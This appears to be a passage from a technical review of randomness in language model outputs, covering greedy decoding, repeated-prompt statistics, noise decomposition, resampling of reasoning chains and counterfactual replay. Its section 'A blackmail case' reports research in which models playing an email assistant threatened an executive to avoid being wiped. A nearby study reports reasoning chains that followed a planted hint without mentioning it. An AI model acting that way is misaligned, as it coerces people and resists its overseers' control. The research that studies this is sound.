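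This kind of repair can fail if it covers only part of the calculation. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared outputs from the same model in two 16-bit formats on the same hardware. They recomputed only the final layer in 32-bit arithmetic when the choice of token was close, which raised the share of identical outputs by 22 to 36 percentage points on one type of processor. The benefit disappeared in batches of eight or more, where errors from earlier layers dominated.

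Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried changing the model instead. During training, they added a penalty whenever the top token led the next one by less than a chosen margin m:

penalty = max(0, m − gap)

They set m to twice a high estimate of the noise, because noise could lower the leading logit by that estimate and raise its rival by the same amount. Compared with ordinary training on the same maths problems, the penalty cut token changes by 35%, and the share of solutions that differed between batches fell from 53.8% to 38.1%. Accuracy also fell, from 35.9% to 33.1%. Smaller margins reduced accuracy less but prevented fewer changes. The remaining changes happened at the same typical logit gap as before, so the method made changes rarer but did not rule them out. The models they trained had at most about half a billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to larger ones.

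This method makes a model more reproducible by widening the margins, but it also turns close preferences into stronger ones, so the model no longer has the policy the investigator set out to measure.

### What greedy decoding hides

Even with perfect arithmetic, greedy decoding shows only which token is most probable. It picks the same token every time whether the top two are split 51/49 or 99/1, although the logit gaps are 0.04 and 4.6. The accounts agent, which stays silent 30% of the time at temperature 1, would look perfectly reliable at temperature zero.

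Greedy decoding does not always produce the model's most likely answer. Suppose an answer starts with token A with probability 0.6 and token B with probability 0.4, and that there are ten equally likely ways to finish after A but only one after B. Each answer starting with A then has probability 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, while the answer starting with B has probability 0.4. Greedy decoding picks A because it chooses the most likely first token without looking ahead, so it produces an answer nearly seven times less likely than the one starting with B.

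Whether this matters depends on what the answers mean. If all ten endings after A mean the same thing, greedy decoding produces the majority answer. But if the ending it picks differs in meaning from every other answer, every greedy run will give an answer that appears in only about 6% of ordinary runs.

### Miller's argument against lowering the temperature

Researchers often set the temperature to zero to make test scores less noisy. Miller (2024) advises against this in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature. To explain why, he splits the variance of the scores into two parts. One comes from the questions, because the model has a better chance on some than on others, and the other comes from sampling, because the model may get the same question right once and wrong the next time.

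In his first example, each question has two possible one-token answers, and the chance p of a correct answer at temperature 1 is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average of p is 1/2 and the average of p² is 1/3, so the variance between questions is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. A single answer has a sampling variance of p(1 − p), which averages 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. At temperature zero, the model always answers correctly if p is above 1/2 and incorrectly if p is below 1/2. This removes the sampling variance, but half the questions now score 1 and half score 0, so the variance between questions triples to 1/4.

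In the second example, p is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1. Three quarters of the questions have p above 1/2, so greedy decoding scores 3/4 on average, although the model's average chance of success is 2/3.

| Range of p | Temperature | Mean score | Variance between questions | Sampling variance, one answer each | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
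| 0 to 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1/3 to 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/27 | 5/27 | 2/9 |
| 1/3 to 1 | 0 | 3/4 | 3/16 | 0 | 3/16 |

In the first example, with one answer per question, the total variance is 1/4 at both temperatures. At temperature 1, the researcher can reduce the sampling part by asking each question several times, or remove it by reading the token probabilities. Four answers per question would halve the total. At temperature zero, there is no sampling part to reduce, so the researcher can reduce the total only by adding questions.

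In the second example the total variance falls from 0.22 to 0.19, but the score is too high by 8.3 percentage points as a measure of the model at temperature 1. Adding questions doesn't correct this. With 1,000 questions, the standard error at temperature zero would be about 1.4 points, so the error bars would be narrow but centered on the wrong value. The mean can also move from 2/3 to 3/4 without the sharp cut-off at 1/3, for example if p ranges from 0 to 1 with density 2p, so that easy questions are more common than hard ones.

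Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) merge Miller's two examples into one in *GYROval*, a test of models' cultural values. In the merged example, the variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4 and the mean from 2/3 to 3/4. This is impossible, because scores of 0 and 1 with a mean of 3/4 always have a variance of 3/16.

The effect on real tasks can be much larger than in these examples. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) tests whether nested expressions survive a round trip through a model's output. Phi-4 scored 35.7% at temperature zero and 13.9% at temperature 1. The paper uses this result to support greedy decoding, which gave the best score and removed the variation between random seeds. That choice makes sense for measuring how well Phi-4 can do the task, but someone who runs the model at temperature 1 should expect the lower score.

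### When temperature zero makes sense

The best argument for temperature zero is that it helps with debugging. If a developer changes one line of a program and the model's answer changes, the developer knows the edit caused it, provided the system is deterministic. Even Joshi and colleagues accept that exact repeatability is extremely valuable for debugging, for checking that an update hasn't broken anything, and for some scientific audits. For these purposes, it doesn't matter much that the greedy answer is unrepresentative, as long as it stays the same.

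Saving compute is a weaker reason to use temperature zero than it first appears. One greedy run per question takes less compute than ten sampled runs, but so does one sampled run, and in Miller's first example one greedy run and one sampled run give equally precise averages. Temperature zero does save compute when a researcher needs one fixed answer per prompt, or when the product itself runs at temperature zero and users will get the greedy answer.

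Some conclusions also hold at either setting. Didenko and colleagues tested eleven models at two temperatures, and the models' ranking on cultural values was stable. *ToolFailBench* reran one model, QwQ-32B, with sampling turned on, and its main score only changed from 75.47% to 75.60%. The model got stuck repeating itself in 22 runs per thousand, down from 34, so greedy decoding may have been causing some of those failures. A small rerun like this takes little compute and helps check whether a result depends on the temperature.

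Reproducibility doesn't require temperature zero. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a paper on randomness in AI agents, points out that a fixed seed makes the sampling repeatable and batch-invariant serving does the same for the arithmetic. With both, a developer can exactly replay an answer drawn at temperature 1 without changing the policy that produced it. Many users of commercial models can't do this, because the provider controls the serving software and may not offer a seed. They can still save every output with the model version and settings, so that others can check the analysis even if nobody can reproduce the run.

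## What does repeating the same prompt establish?

An investigator can send the same prompt many times and count the results, even if the API returns no token probabilities or the model reasons at length before it answers. Each run is one sample from the model's distribution of responses to that prompt, so the share of runs that end in a report estimates the probability of a report.

Suppose the accounts agent reports the suspicious payment in 70 of 100 runs. The standard error is √(0.70 × 0.30 / 100), or about 0.046. The simplest 95% interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, but this fails near 0 and 1. An agent that reported in all 100 runs would get an interval of zero width, as if silence were impossible. The Wilson interval avoids the problem by including every true rate that is compatible with the observed count. With p̂ for the observed share, n for the number of runs and z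 = 1.96, its two ends are

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If the agent reports in 70 of 100 runs, the interval is 0.60 to 0.78. If it reports in all 100, the interval is 0.96 to 1, so the agent might still fail to report in almost 4% of runs.

| Runs | Reports | Standard error | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 0.145 | 0.40–0.89 |
| 100 | 70 | 0.046 | 0.60–0.78 |
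| 1,000 | 700 | 0.014 | 0.67–0.73 |
| 10,000 | 7,000 | 0.005 | 0.69–0.71 |

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) tests how much models' reasoning scores vary between runs. When it compared models, the median width of the 95% intervals fell from 3.19 percentage points with ten runs to 1.85 with thirty, close to the 1.84 expected from this rule.

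The rule does not determine how many runs are enough. *Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity* (2026) had a model rate one image 5,000 times and settled on 50 runs per image because the error curve looked flat from there on. But a curve of this shape always flattens eventually, regardless of how much precision the investigator needs. For the accounts agent, 50 runs would still leave a standard error of 6.5 points.

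Fewer runs are enough if the investigator only wants to know which answer is more common. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) collected 20 responses per prompt from Llama 3.1 8B and found that a single response matched the majority verdict for 92.5% of prompts. Agreement rose to 95% with three responses. But an investigator who recorded only the majority verdict would classify the accounts agent as one that reports, and would miss the 30% of runs in which it stays silent.

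Repeating a prompt narrows the interval around the rate for that exact prompt but doesn't measure the rate for any other. In the earlier example, adding a sentence saying that the finance director had approved the payment lowered the rate from 0.70 to 0.40. A million runs of the original prompt would estimate its rate to within a tenth of a percentage point, but they wouldn't show that the added sentence lowers it.

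### When the runs are not independent

These formulas assume that every run is an independent draw from the same distribution. This requires a fresh conversation for each run, no memory shared between runs, and the same model version and settings throughout.

If the investigator repeats the question within one chat, each new prompt includes the earlier answers, so 100 answers from one chat are answers to 100 different prompts. An earlier answer may make the same answer more likely the next time, or the repeated question may act as a hint that the first answer was wrong.

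Runs in fresh conversations are not always independent. Some chat products insert notes from a user's earlier conversations into new ones, and an agent that saves a draft report in a shared folder changes what the next run finds there. A provider may also store an answer and return it when the same prompt arrives again, so 100 identical answers could amount to a single sample. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, used only open models they could run themselves, partly to rule out hidden caches. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) instead checked its data for duplicates and found 100 unique samples for every combination of model, prompt and temperature. This check works for long replies but not for one-word answers, which repeat even without a cache.

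The model can change during a study even if its name stays the same. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists possible changes that include further training, storing the weights with fewer digits and editing the hidden instructions. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) measured how often models change by sending the letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve particular models. They recorded the log probabilities of the first token and flagged only jumps far outside an endpoint's usual fluctuation. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, 34 of them affecting open-weights models, and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. None of the four providers they asked explained the changes, and the method cannot distinguish new weights from new hardware or software. At the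 overall rate of 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, a month of testing on one endpoint would have about a 7% chance of including one.

A change midway through the runs can produce an overall rate that is true of neither version. If the agent reports in 45 of the first 50 runs and 25 of the next 50, the total is 70 out of 100, with the same Wilson interval as before. Comparing the two halves would reveal the drop from 90% to 50%.

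Settings can change by accident during an experiment. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems, with each of two prompts. Twenty requests to GPT-4.1 used half the planned limit on answer length. For two other models, the limit differed between halves of the benchmark, and the researchers left both models out of their pooled results. They also acknowledge that they could not detect caching or gradual changes on the providers' side.

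### Noise from answers and noise from questions

Most published scores average over many questions, which adds another source of uncertainty. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, starts from Miller's split of the variance and uses "prediction noise" for the part from sampling (the within-prompt variance, averaged over the questions) and "data noise" for the part from the questions (the between-prompt variance). The two add up to the total noise.

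In Wang's paired method, both models answer the same questions, and the analysis takes the difference in their scores on each question. A hard question lowers both scores, so taking the difference removes much of the effect of difficulty. But each model's answers are sampled independently, so the two sampling variances add.

In Miller's first example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Suppose that, on each question, two models have the same chance of success. If they answer separate sets of questions, the variance of the difference between their scores is 1/2 per question, with 1/6 from the questions and 1/3 from sampling. If they are paired on the same set, only the 1/3 from sampling remains. Averaging ten answers per question then cuts the paired variance to 1/30, but the unpaired variance only to 1/5, because the 1/6 from the questions remains.

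Averaging works on prediction noise because the luck in independent draws cancels out. As the number of answers grows, the average for each question settles on the model's true success rate there. These rates still differ from one question to the next, and a test with other questions would have given a different score. Only more questions reduce that part. Zhou and colleagues write the variance of a score with N questions and R runs of each as

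variance = (between-prompt variance + within-prompt variance / R) / N

Wang had about 1,000 answers per question from each model for MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems. Models with similar overall accuracy also had similar success rates on individual questions, so the paired data noise was much smaller than the prediction noise. This was usually true across the study's benchmarks, so averaging several answers per question can make a comparison much more sensitive.

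With few answers per question, sampling randomness is easy to mistake for data noise, the real differences between questions. When Wang used only five answers per question on MATH500, the uncorrected estimate of data noise was off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions. Subtracting the expected contribution of sampling randomness reduced the error to an acceptable level.

For SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, Wang used leaderboard data with a single answer per task, which is enough to estimate the total noise but not to divide it into the two kinds. The total still followed a rule that held across most benchmarks. If two models both score about p on N questions, the standard error of the difference is close to √(p(1 − p)/N). Wang derives this by assuming that, on most questions, a given model is either nearly always right or nearly always wrong. With 500 questions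 and scores around 70%, the standard error is about 2 points, so a lead of less than 4 points could easily be luck.

Temperature affects the balance between prediction noise and data noise. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise was larger at temperature 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. This matches Miller's warning that lowering the temperature can turn variance among repeated answers into variance between questions without removing it.

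Repetition helped much less in the programming test by Zhou and colleagues, who ran their models at temperature 0.3. Even unlimited runs would have narrowed the confidence interval for the median model's score by only 14%. About 80% of the problems had the same pass-or-fail result on all five runs, so there was little randomness to average out. This is consistent with Wang's results because Zhou and colleagues calculated the limit for one model's score, which keeps all of the data noise, while Wang measured differences between similar models, where pairing removes most of it.

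Zhou and colleagues also warn against treating a model's 495 runs under one prompt, five on each of 99 problems, as independent trials. Doing so made the interval about half as wide as it should be for predicting scores on new problems, because five runs of one problem mostly repeat the same information. For the score on these 99 problems alone, the interval was about twice as wide as necessary, because the calculation treated known differences in difficulty as random variation.

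Enough runs can make any difference, however small, statistically significant. Wang gives the example of two models, one that answers each question correctly 60% of the time and another that does so 61% of the time. Repetition will eventually show that the second is better, but the investigator still has to decide whether one percentage point matters.

### Using repeats as a control

Repeats also provide a control for experiments that edit the prompt. The investigator runs the original prompt twice and counts how many answers change, then runs the edited prompt and counts how many answers differ from the original. Only the excess over the first count is evidence that the edit had an effect.

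*Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, August 2026) used this design to test the effect of label order. Ten models rated the sentiment of 200 sentences from film reviews on a five-point scale, at temperature 0.7. In one version, 1 meant "very negative" and 5 "very positive", and in the other the numbers were reversed in the instructions and the 25 worked examples. The study then converted the answers to a common scale, so the ratings of a model unaffected by the numbering would differ between versions only through sampling noise.

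| Model | Changed on repeating the prompt | Changed on reversing the labels | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 10.5% | < 0.001 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.0% | 16.5% | < 0.001 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 6.0% | 18.5% | < 0.001 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6.0% | 18.5% | < 0.001 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.5% | 13.0% | 0.001 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.0% | 10.0% | 0.022 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 16.0% | 21.0% | 0.067 |
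| Grok 4.3 | 7.5% | 9.5% | 0.240 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 13.5% | 15.5% | 0.298 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 13.0% | 14.5% | 0.338 |

The p-values come from McNemar's test, which uses only the sentences whose rating changed in exactly one of the two comparisons. If reversing the labels had no effect, the change would be equally likely to occur in either comparison. Six of the ten models changed significantly more ratings after the reversal than on a simple repeat.

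The other four results do not rule out an effect of label order on those models. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both had an excess of ten sentences, but GPT-5.4's rise from 10 to 20 was significant and DeepSeek's rise from 32 to 42 was not. More noise can hide an effect of the same size. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, found the same thing when they changed patients' gender in medical questions. On one question, the answers of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B shifted by almost the same amount, but only the larger model's shift was significant, because its answers varied less from run to run.

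Wang, Zhou and colleagues argue that the four models do have a bias that the noise obscures, because all ten models changed some answers after the reversal under greedy decoding. But they assumed that greedy decoding gives identical results every time and reported no repeat run to check this. They also let OpenRouter choose the provider, so serving noise or a switch of provider could explain some of those changes. The effect of label order on these four models is best treated as undecided.

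Counting changed answers is a crude way to measure an edit's effect. Suppose there are two possible answers, and a model gives the first with probability p on the original prompt and q on the edited one. Two runs of the original disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), while one run of each prompt disagrees with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). The second probability minus the first is (q − p)(1 − 2p), which is zero whenever p is 1/2. An edit could therefore move the model from 0.5 to 0.9 without changing the expected rate of disagreement. If an edit moved the accounts agent from 0.70 to 0.90, answers would change less often (34%) than with repetition alone (42%).

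Repeating the edited prompt as well lets the investigator compare how often outputs differ between the two prompts with the average of how often they differ within each prompt. The excess is (p − q)², which is zero only if the rates p and q are equal.

The direction of the changes also helps distinguish a real effect from chance. If the finance director's approval lowers the agent's reporting rate from 0.70 to 0.40, about 54 of 100 pairs will differ, compared with 42 from repetition alone. That gap could easily be luck, but about 42 of the 54 changes will go from reporting to silence and only 12 the other way. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) uses a test of this kind to judge edits to a model's weights, because running the unchanged model again also altered some answers. An edit with no effect should produce about as many changes in each direction. The test can miss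 an edit that raises the rate on some questions and lowers it on others.

If the investigator can run each prompt many times, comparing the two rates directly is simpler. With 70 reports in 100 runs before the edit and 40 in 100 after it, the difference is about 4.5 times its standard error. Passing the repeat control still does not show that the meaning of the edit caused the change. In the study by Yang and colleagues, most of the effects that passed this test were no larger than those of harmless paraphrases.

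### What a stable split can mean

If the accounts agent reports in 70% of 10,000 independent runs, those runs firmly establish the reporting rate for that prompt, but not the reason for it.

The agent may be nearly indifferent between reporting and staying silent. If the logits for the two actions are only 0.85 apart, a modest change in the case could reverse which is more likely.

The policy may also mix two consistent behaviours. For example, 70% of replies might begin by describing the agent as an auditor with a duty to report, and the rest by describing it as an assistant that leaves such matters to its employer. If the matching action almost always followed each opening, the 70% would be the chance of the first opening, not a sign of near-indifference between the two actions. An ambiguous prompt can also produce such a mixture.

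Or the split may be an artefact of training that sharpened the distribution. The model might initially have favoured reporting by 0.2 logits, or 55% to 45%, before later training multiplied all logit gaps by 4.25. The gap would then be 0.85 and the rate 70%, the same as if the operator had lowered the temperature from 1 to about 0.24. The order of the options would be unchanged, and the apparent strength of the preference would come from the training procedure. Wang makes a similar point about test scores. A model that answers every question correctly 60% of the time already gives the right answer more often than any other answer, so training could raise the score to 90% just by sharpening the distribution.

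Pinhanez and colleagues provide some evidence of how much training can affect consistency. They asked models each question in a multiple-choice exam ten times and called a model consistent on a question if at least nine answers were the same. At temperature 0.7, the base version of Llama 3 8B, which has not been trained to follow instructions, was consistent on 25% of questions. The instruction-tuned version was consistent on 62%, while its accuracy was only 11 points higher, at 63%. The tuned version of Granite 3.1 8B was also much more consistent than the base version (57% compared with 28%), with a smaller difference in accuracy (62% compared with 54%).

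Sharpening would explain these results, but the tuned models also knew more answers or were better at giving them in the required format. The researchers usually cut replies off after three tokens, which may have disadvantaged the base models. Ten repeats are also few, since a question on which a model's answers split 70/30 would pass as consistent about 15% of the time.

The outcomes of repeated runs alone cannot distinguish indifference, a mixture and sharpening. In each case, every run has the same 0.70 chance of ending in a report, so any given sequence of outcomes has the same probability under all three. An investigator with access to the model from before its final training could look for sharpening by comparing its logits with the final model's. To detect a mixture, the investigator would have to read the full text of the runs and find where those that end in a report diverge from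 those that end in silence.

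## How can the effect of chance be traced through a long answer?

When a model reasons before it answers, the sampler makes hundreds or thousands of draws, and an early one can settle the outcome. Suppose the accounts agent now writes a chain of thought about the suspicious payment before it acts, and reports it in 60% of runs. At the end of any one chain, the token probabilities may show that the agent is 99% certain to report, or 99% certain to stay silent. These figures don't conflict, because the 60% is an average over all the chains the agent could have written:

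P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(chain | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, chain)

If 60.2% of chains lead to a report with probability 0.99 and the rest lead to one with probability 0.01, the overall probability of a report is 0.60, and the variance between runs is 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24. The draw that follows a finished chain contributes 0.99 × 0.01, or about 4% of that variance. The other 96% comes from draws made while the agent was writing the chain, and an investigator who reads only the token probabilities at the final answer will miss it.

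Real chains behave similarly. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) picked ten maths problems that a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They studied only the part of each chain before convergence, the point after which more than 98% of newly generated endings give the same answer.

Nobody can compute the sum directly because there are too many possible chains. Repeating the prompt gives an estimate of the sum, but finding where chance affected an answer requires stopping partway through it.

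### Cutting an answer and regenerating the rest

The investigator takes one finished answer, cuts it at some position, has the model write many new endings from there, and counts the outcomes. Repeating this at every position gives a curve of outcome rates that starts at the model's overall rate for the prompt and ends at the outcome of the original answer. A sudden jump marks a fork, where the choice of one token or sentence changed the likely outcome.

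In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) traced the effect of chance through GPT-3.5's answers. They produced one answer to each question by greedy decoding. At each token position in that answer, they took up to ten alternative tokens with a probability of at least 5%, generated 30 endings for each, and weighted the results by the token's probability. Analyzing one answer required generating about a million tokens, so they used only 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

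In one question, the model had to identify an actress. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common outcome until token 34, where the model named Mia Sara instead. From then on, nearly every continuation gave the wrong answer. The model's confidence was about 40% if measured at the first token and about 100% at the last. A statistical test found at least one sudden change in 63% of the puzzles about joining letters and 43% of the MMLU exam questions, but in none of the coin-flip problems. Some changes occurred at unexpected tokens. In one arithmetic problem, the most common answer was $3,528 if the next token opened a parenthesis and $504 if a different token followed.

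If the original answer was a random draw, the jumps show how much of the variance each step contributes. Suppose the accounts agent opens its chain by describing itself as an auditor 60% of the time and as an assistant the other 40%. It reports in 90% of runs after the auditor opening and 15% after the assistant opening, so the average is still 0.60. The variance due to the opening is 0.6 × 0.30² + 0.4 × 0.45² = 0.135, or 56% of the total variance of 0.24, and later draws account for the rest. This calculation doesn't work for a greedy answer, such as those in the 2024 study, because its tokens are not random draws.

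### How many endings are enough

Each point on the curve is an estimate from a limited number of endings, so the curve itself has sampling noise. With 30 endings and a true rate of 60%, the standard error is 9 percentage points, and the difference between two neighbouring positions has a standard error of nearly 13. In a chain of 144 sentences, the average length in Bogdan and colleagues' study, chance alone would make six or seven neighbouring pairs differ by more than two standard errors, even if no sentence mattered.

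Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (*Forking Fast*, 2026) tested how much of the movement in these curves is real. They generated 200 endings at every token or sentence for 100 exam questions with two 8-billion-parameter models, and 1,000 endings at every token for two of the questions. With that much data, the curves became smooth apart from jumps at a few forks. The disagreement between estimates from separate batches of endings shrank almost exactly with the square root of the batch size, as pure sampling noise would. Most of the jitter in small samples was therefore noise rather than a sign that the model was sensitive to every token.

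They also offer an estimator that needs fewer endings. It looks for likely forks and pools the counts of neighbouring positions between them. With 30 endings at every fourth token, pooling was about as accurate as using 3.3 times as many endings without it. At the largest forks, where accuracy matters most, the pooled estimates were slightly worse than the raw counts. Cutting the answer only at every sixteenth token effectively missed the forks. The study covered only multiple-choice questions and small models, so an agent's free choice of action may produce curves of a different shape.

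Another way to save computation is to cut only where the next token is uncertain. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) found that cuts where this uncertainty jumped most produced about 1.36 times as many distinct final answers as cuts where it jumped least. But the choice of an uncertain token does not always affect the outcome. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives an example in which the next word could be "company" or "company's", but the endings generated from each agree.

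Some studies force an immediate answer instead of regenerating the ending. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) closes the reasoning after each step and asks for the answer, and *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) measures the probabilities of cooperating and defecting after every sentence. This shows what the model would answer if stopped there, which can differ from the answer it would reach if it continued. Suppose the accounts agent always checks the ledger near the end, and the check always leads to a report. Forced answers would change sharply at the check, although chance played no part in it, while the curve from regenerated endings would stay flat because every ending would include the check. When Bogdan and colleagues tried both methods, calculation sentences looked most important with forced answers, while regenerated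 endings gave more weight to sentences that made a plan or went back on an earlier step.

### A blackmail case

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) used resampling to test an explanation of why a model chose blackmail. In the scenario, adapted from Anthropic's research on agentic misalignment, the model plays an email assistant called Alex. It reads that the company will wipe it at 5 pm and that the executive in charge of the wipe is having an affair. In some runs, Alex threatens to expose him. The chain of thought may include a sentence such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", and readers would probably conclude that the model resorted to blackmail to save itself.

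For each of four reasoning models with public weights, Macar and colleagues took 20 reasoning chains that ended in blackmail and generated 100 endings from every sentence. They measured a sentence's effect by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outcomes with and without it, which is zero if the outcomes are equally likely either way. Their first version of the measure gave every type of sentence roughly the same importance. Such a measure can mislead partly because a model may write the same idea again a few sentences after the cut. They therefore repeated the cut whenever the idea came back, counted the cuts needed to remove it, and measured the outcomes in runs where it never returned.

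Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four cuts, fewer than any other type. Without them, the outcomes diverged by only 0.001 to 0.003. For a two-way choice split 60/40, a divergence of 0.003 corresponds to a shift of about four percentage points. Sentences that planned the blackmail were harder to remove and had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues conclude that the self-preservation sentences were mostly a justification and that the decision came from spotting leverage and forming a plan.

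The evidence that survival sentences have little effect is stronger than the evidence that plans have a large one. If a plan to threaten the executive never returns anywhere in the chain, the run is unlikely to end in a threat, so the measure almost guarantees that planning sentences show a large effect. The prompt, including the news of the wipe, also stayed the same throughout. A threat to the model's existence could influence every ending without any sentence mentioning it, and detecting that would require changing the prompt. Macar and colleagues call the survival result a null finding and say it does not settle whether self-preservation is at work inside the models.

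They also tried to dissuade the models from blackmail by inserting sentences into the reasoning that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns. Handwritten sentences had little effect on the rate of blackmail. Sentences with the same meaning that the model had generated itself at that point had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated blackmail. An investigator who tried only handwritten edits could wrongly conclude that the reasoning doesn't influence the choice.

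Some influences build up over an answer instead of acting at a single point. Macar and colleagues gave a model exam questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They picked 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each, a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then placed increasingly long opening portions of each chain in a prompt without the hint and generated 100 endings from each portion. The share of endings that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually as the portions grew. Some rise was inevitable, because they had picked chains that ended in that answer. Isolating the hint's effect would require comparing this rise with the rise in chains that reached the same answer without a hint. They also compared all chains generated with and without hints, which avoids this selection problem. The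 word "Wait", which often introduces second thoughts, appeared 30% less often in chains generated with a hint.

### Decisions that come before the text

Some studies of models' internal states suggest that chance within the chain of reasoning has little effect on the outcome. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained a simple classifier on activations, the values a network computes as it processes text. The classifier could predict whether a reasoning model would call a tool, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. Altering the activations along the direction the classifier used changed the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. But *Why2Speak* (2026), on a different task, found that the decision formed late in the chain.

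Runs of the same prompt end differently because different tokens are sampled, not because the network made a different decision before the first token. At that point it has processed the same text in every run, so its activations are identical apart from serving noise. Those activations may be enough to estimate that the accounts agent reports 60% of the time, but not to predict which runs will end in a report. A classifier that predicts outcomes well from them must be picking up differences between prompts.

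### Replaying the draws

Regenerated endings show how often each outcome follows from a given point, but they use new random numbers, so they don't show what one particular run would have done with a different prompt. To find that out, the investigator has to change the text and keep the original random numbers, as Chatzi and colleagues do by storing the generator's states. Restarting from the same seed would not be enough, because the model now reads part of its old answer as input, and the random numbers would be applied to the wrong tokens.

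They use the Gumbel-max sampler, which adds random noise to each token's logit and picks the token with the highest total, because it has a property called counterfactual stability. This means that a replay with the same noise can switch from the original token to another only if the other token's probability has been multiplied by a larger factor than the original's. Suppose token A has a probability of 0.6 and token B 0.4, and the sampler picks A. If an edit raises A to 0.7, the replay must pick A again, because A had already won with a smaller lead.

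Replaying the noise makes the effect of an edit easier to see. In the one-token version of the accounts example, the finance director's approval lowered the reporting rate from 0.70 to 0.40. With fresh noise, 54% of paired runs would differ, some in the wrong direction. With replayed noise, 30% would differ, and every change would be from a report to silence. After 100 pairs, the standard error of the estimated drop would be 4.6 percentage points with replayed noise and 6.7 with fresh noise. Matching the smaller error with fresh noise would take about 214 pairs.

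Chatzi and colleagues used replay to look for bias in census records that Llama 3 8B wrote for 114 fictional people. The men and the women had the same median income, so comparing medians would not have revealed any bias. The researchers then changed each person's sex and replayed the rest of the record. Most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when their sex was changed to female, and most women's stayed the same or rose when theirs was changed to male.

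### Giving two models the same luck

The noise can also stay the same while the model changes. Corvelo Benz and colleagues call this coupled generation and prove that it leaves the expected difference between two models' scores unchanged. What changes is the variance of that difference:

variance with separate noise = variance with shared noise + 2 × covariance

The covariance is between the two models' scores when they share noise. It is positive if the same draws tend to make both models right or both wrong, and sharing the noise then reduces the number of samples needed. In a comparison of Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on computer science questions, sharing noise reduced the number of samples needed to reach the same error by 40%. The reduction rose to 75% for more similar models but nearly disappeared for very different ones, whose scores were almost uncorrelated.

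Shared noise can even change how models rank when an evaluation counts head-to-head wins. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with three models and two prompts. Each prompt has two possible answers, and the user prefers one of them. A model wins a comparison only if it gives the preferred answer and its opponent does not.

| Model | Preferred answer, prompt 1 | Preferred answer, prompt 2 | Average | Win rate, separate noise | Win rate, shared noise |
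|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.700 | 0.155 | 0.053 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.690 | 0.157 | 0.023 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.695 | 0.162 | 0.030 |

Model 1 ranks last with separate noise and first with shared noise. The shared-noise ranking matches the order of the averages. The separate-noise ranking would persist even with unlimited samples, so it isn't caused by too little data.

The reversal depends on how the evaluation treats ties. With two possible answers, a model's wins minus its losses against any opponent are the same on average whether or not the two models share noise. So if a tie counted as half a win, both methods would rank model 1 first, followed by models 3 and 2. An evaluator here could remove the reversal by changing the scoring rule, without controlling the sampler. For open-ended answers, which can differ in quality by many degrees, counting ties as half a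 win doesn't guarantee that the two methods agree.

The effect on real models was milder. Corvelo Benz and colleagues had GPT-4o judge six Llama models' answers to 500 questions, with ten sets of noise for each. The 8-billion-parameter model tied for first place with a compressed copy of itself when the noise was separate. With shared noise, the two gave equally good answers more often and the original ranked first alone, but no two models switched order.

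### Where replay breaks down

To replay a run, the investigator needs the noise used in the original, so they must control the sampler or at least record its state. Comparing two models also requires a shared vocabulary, since each noise value belongs to a particular token. Trimming the candidate tokens with top-p or top-k can break the stability guarantee, but in Chatzi and colleagues' tests, replayed texts were still closer to the original than texts generated with fresh noise.

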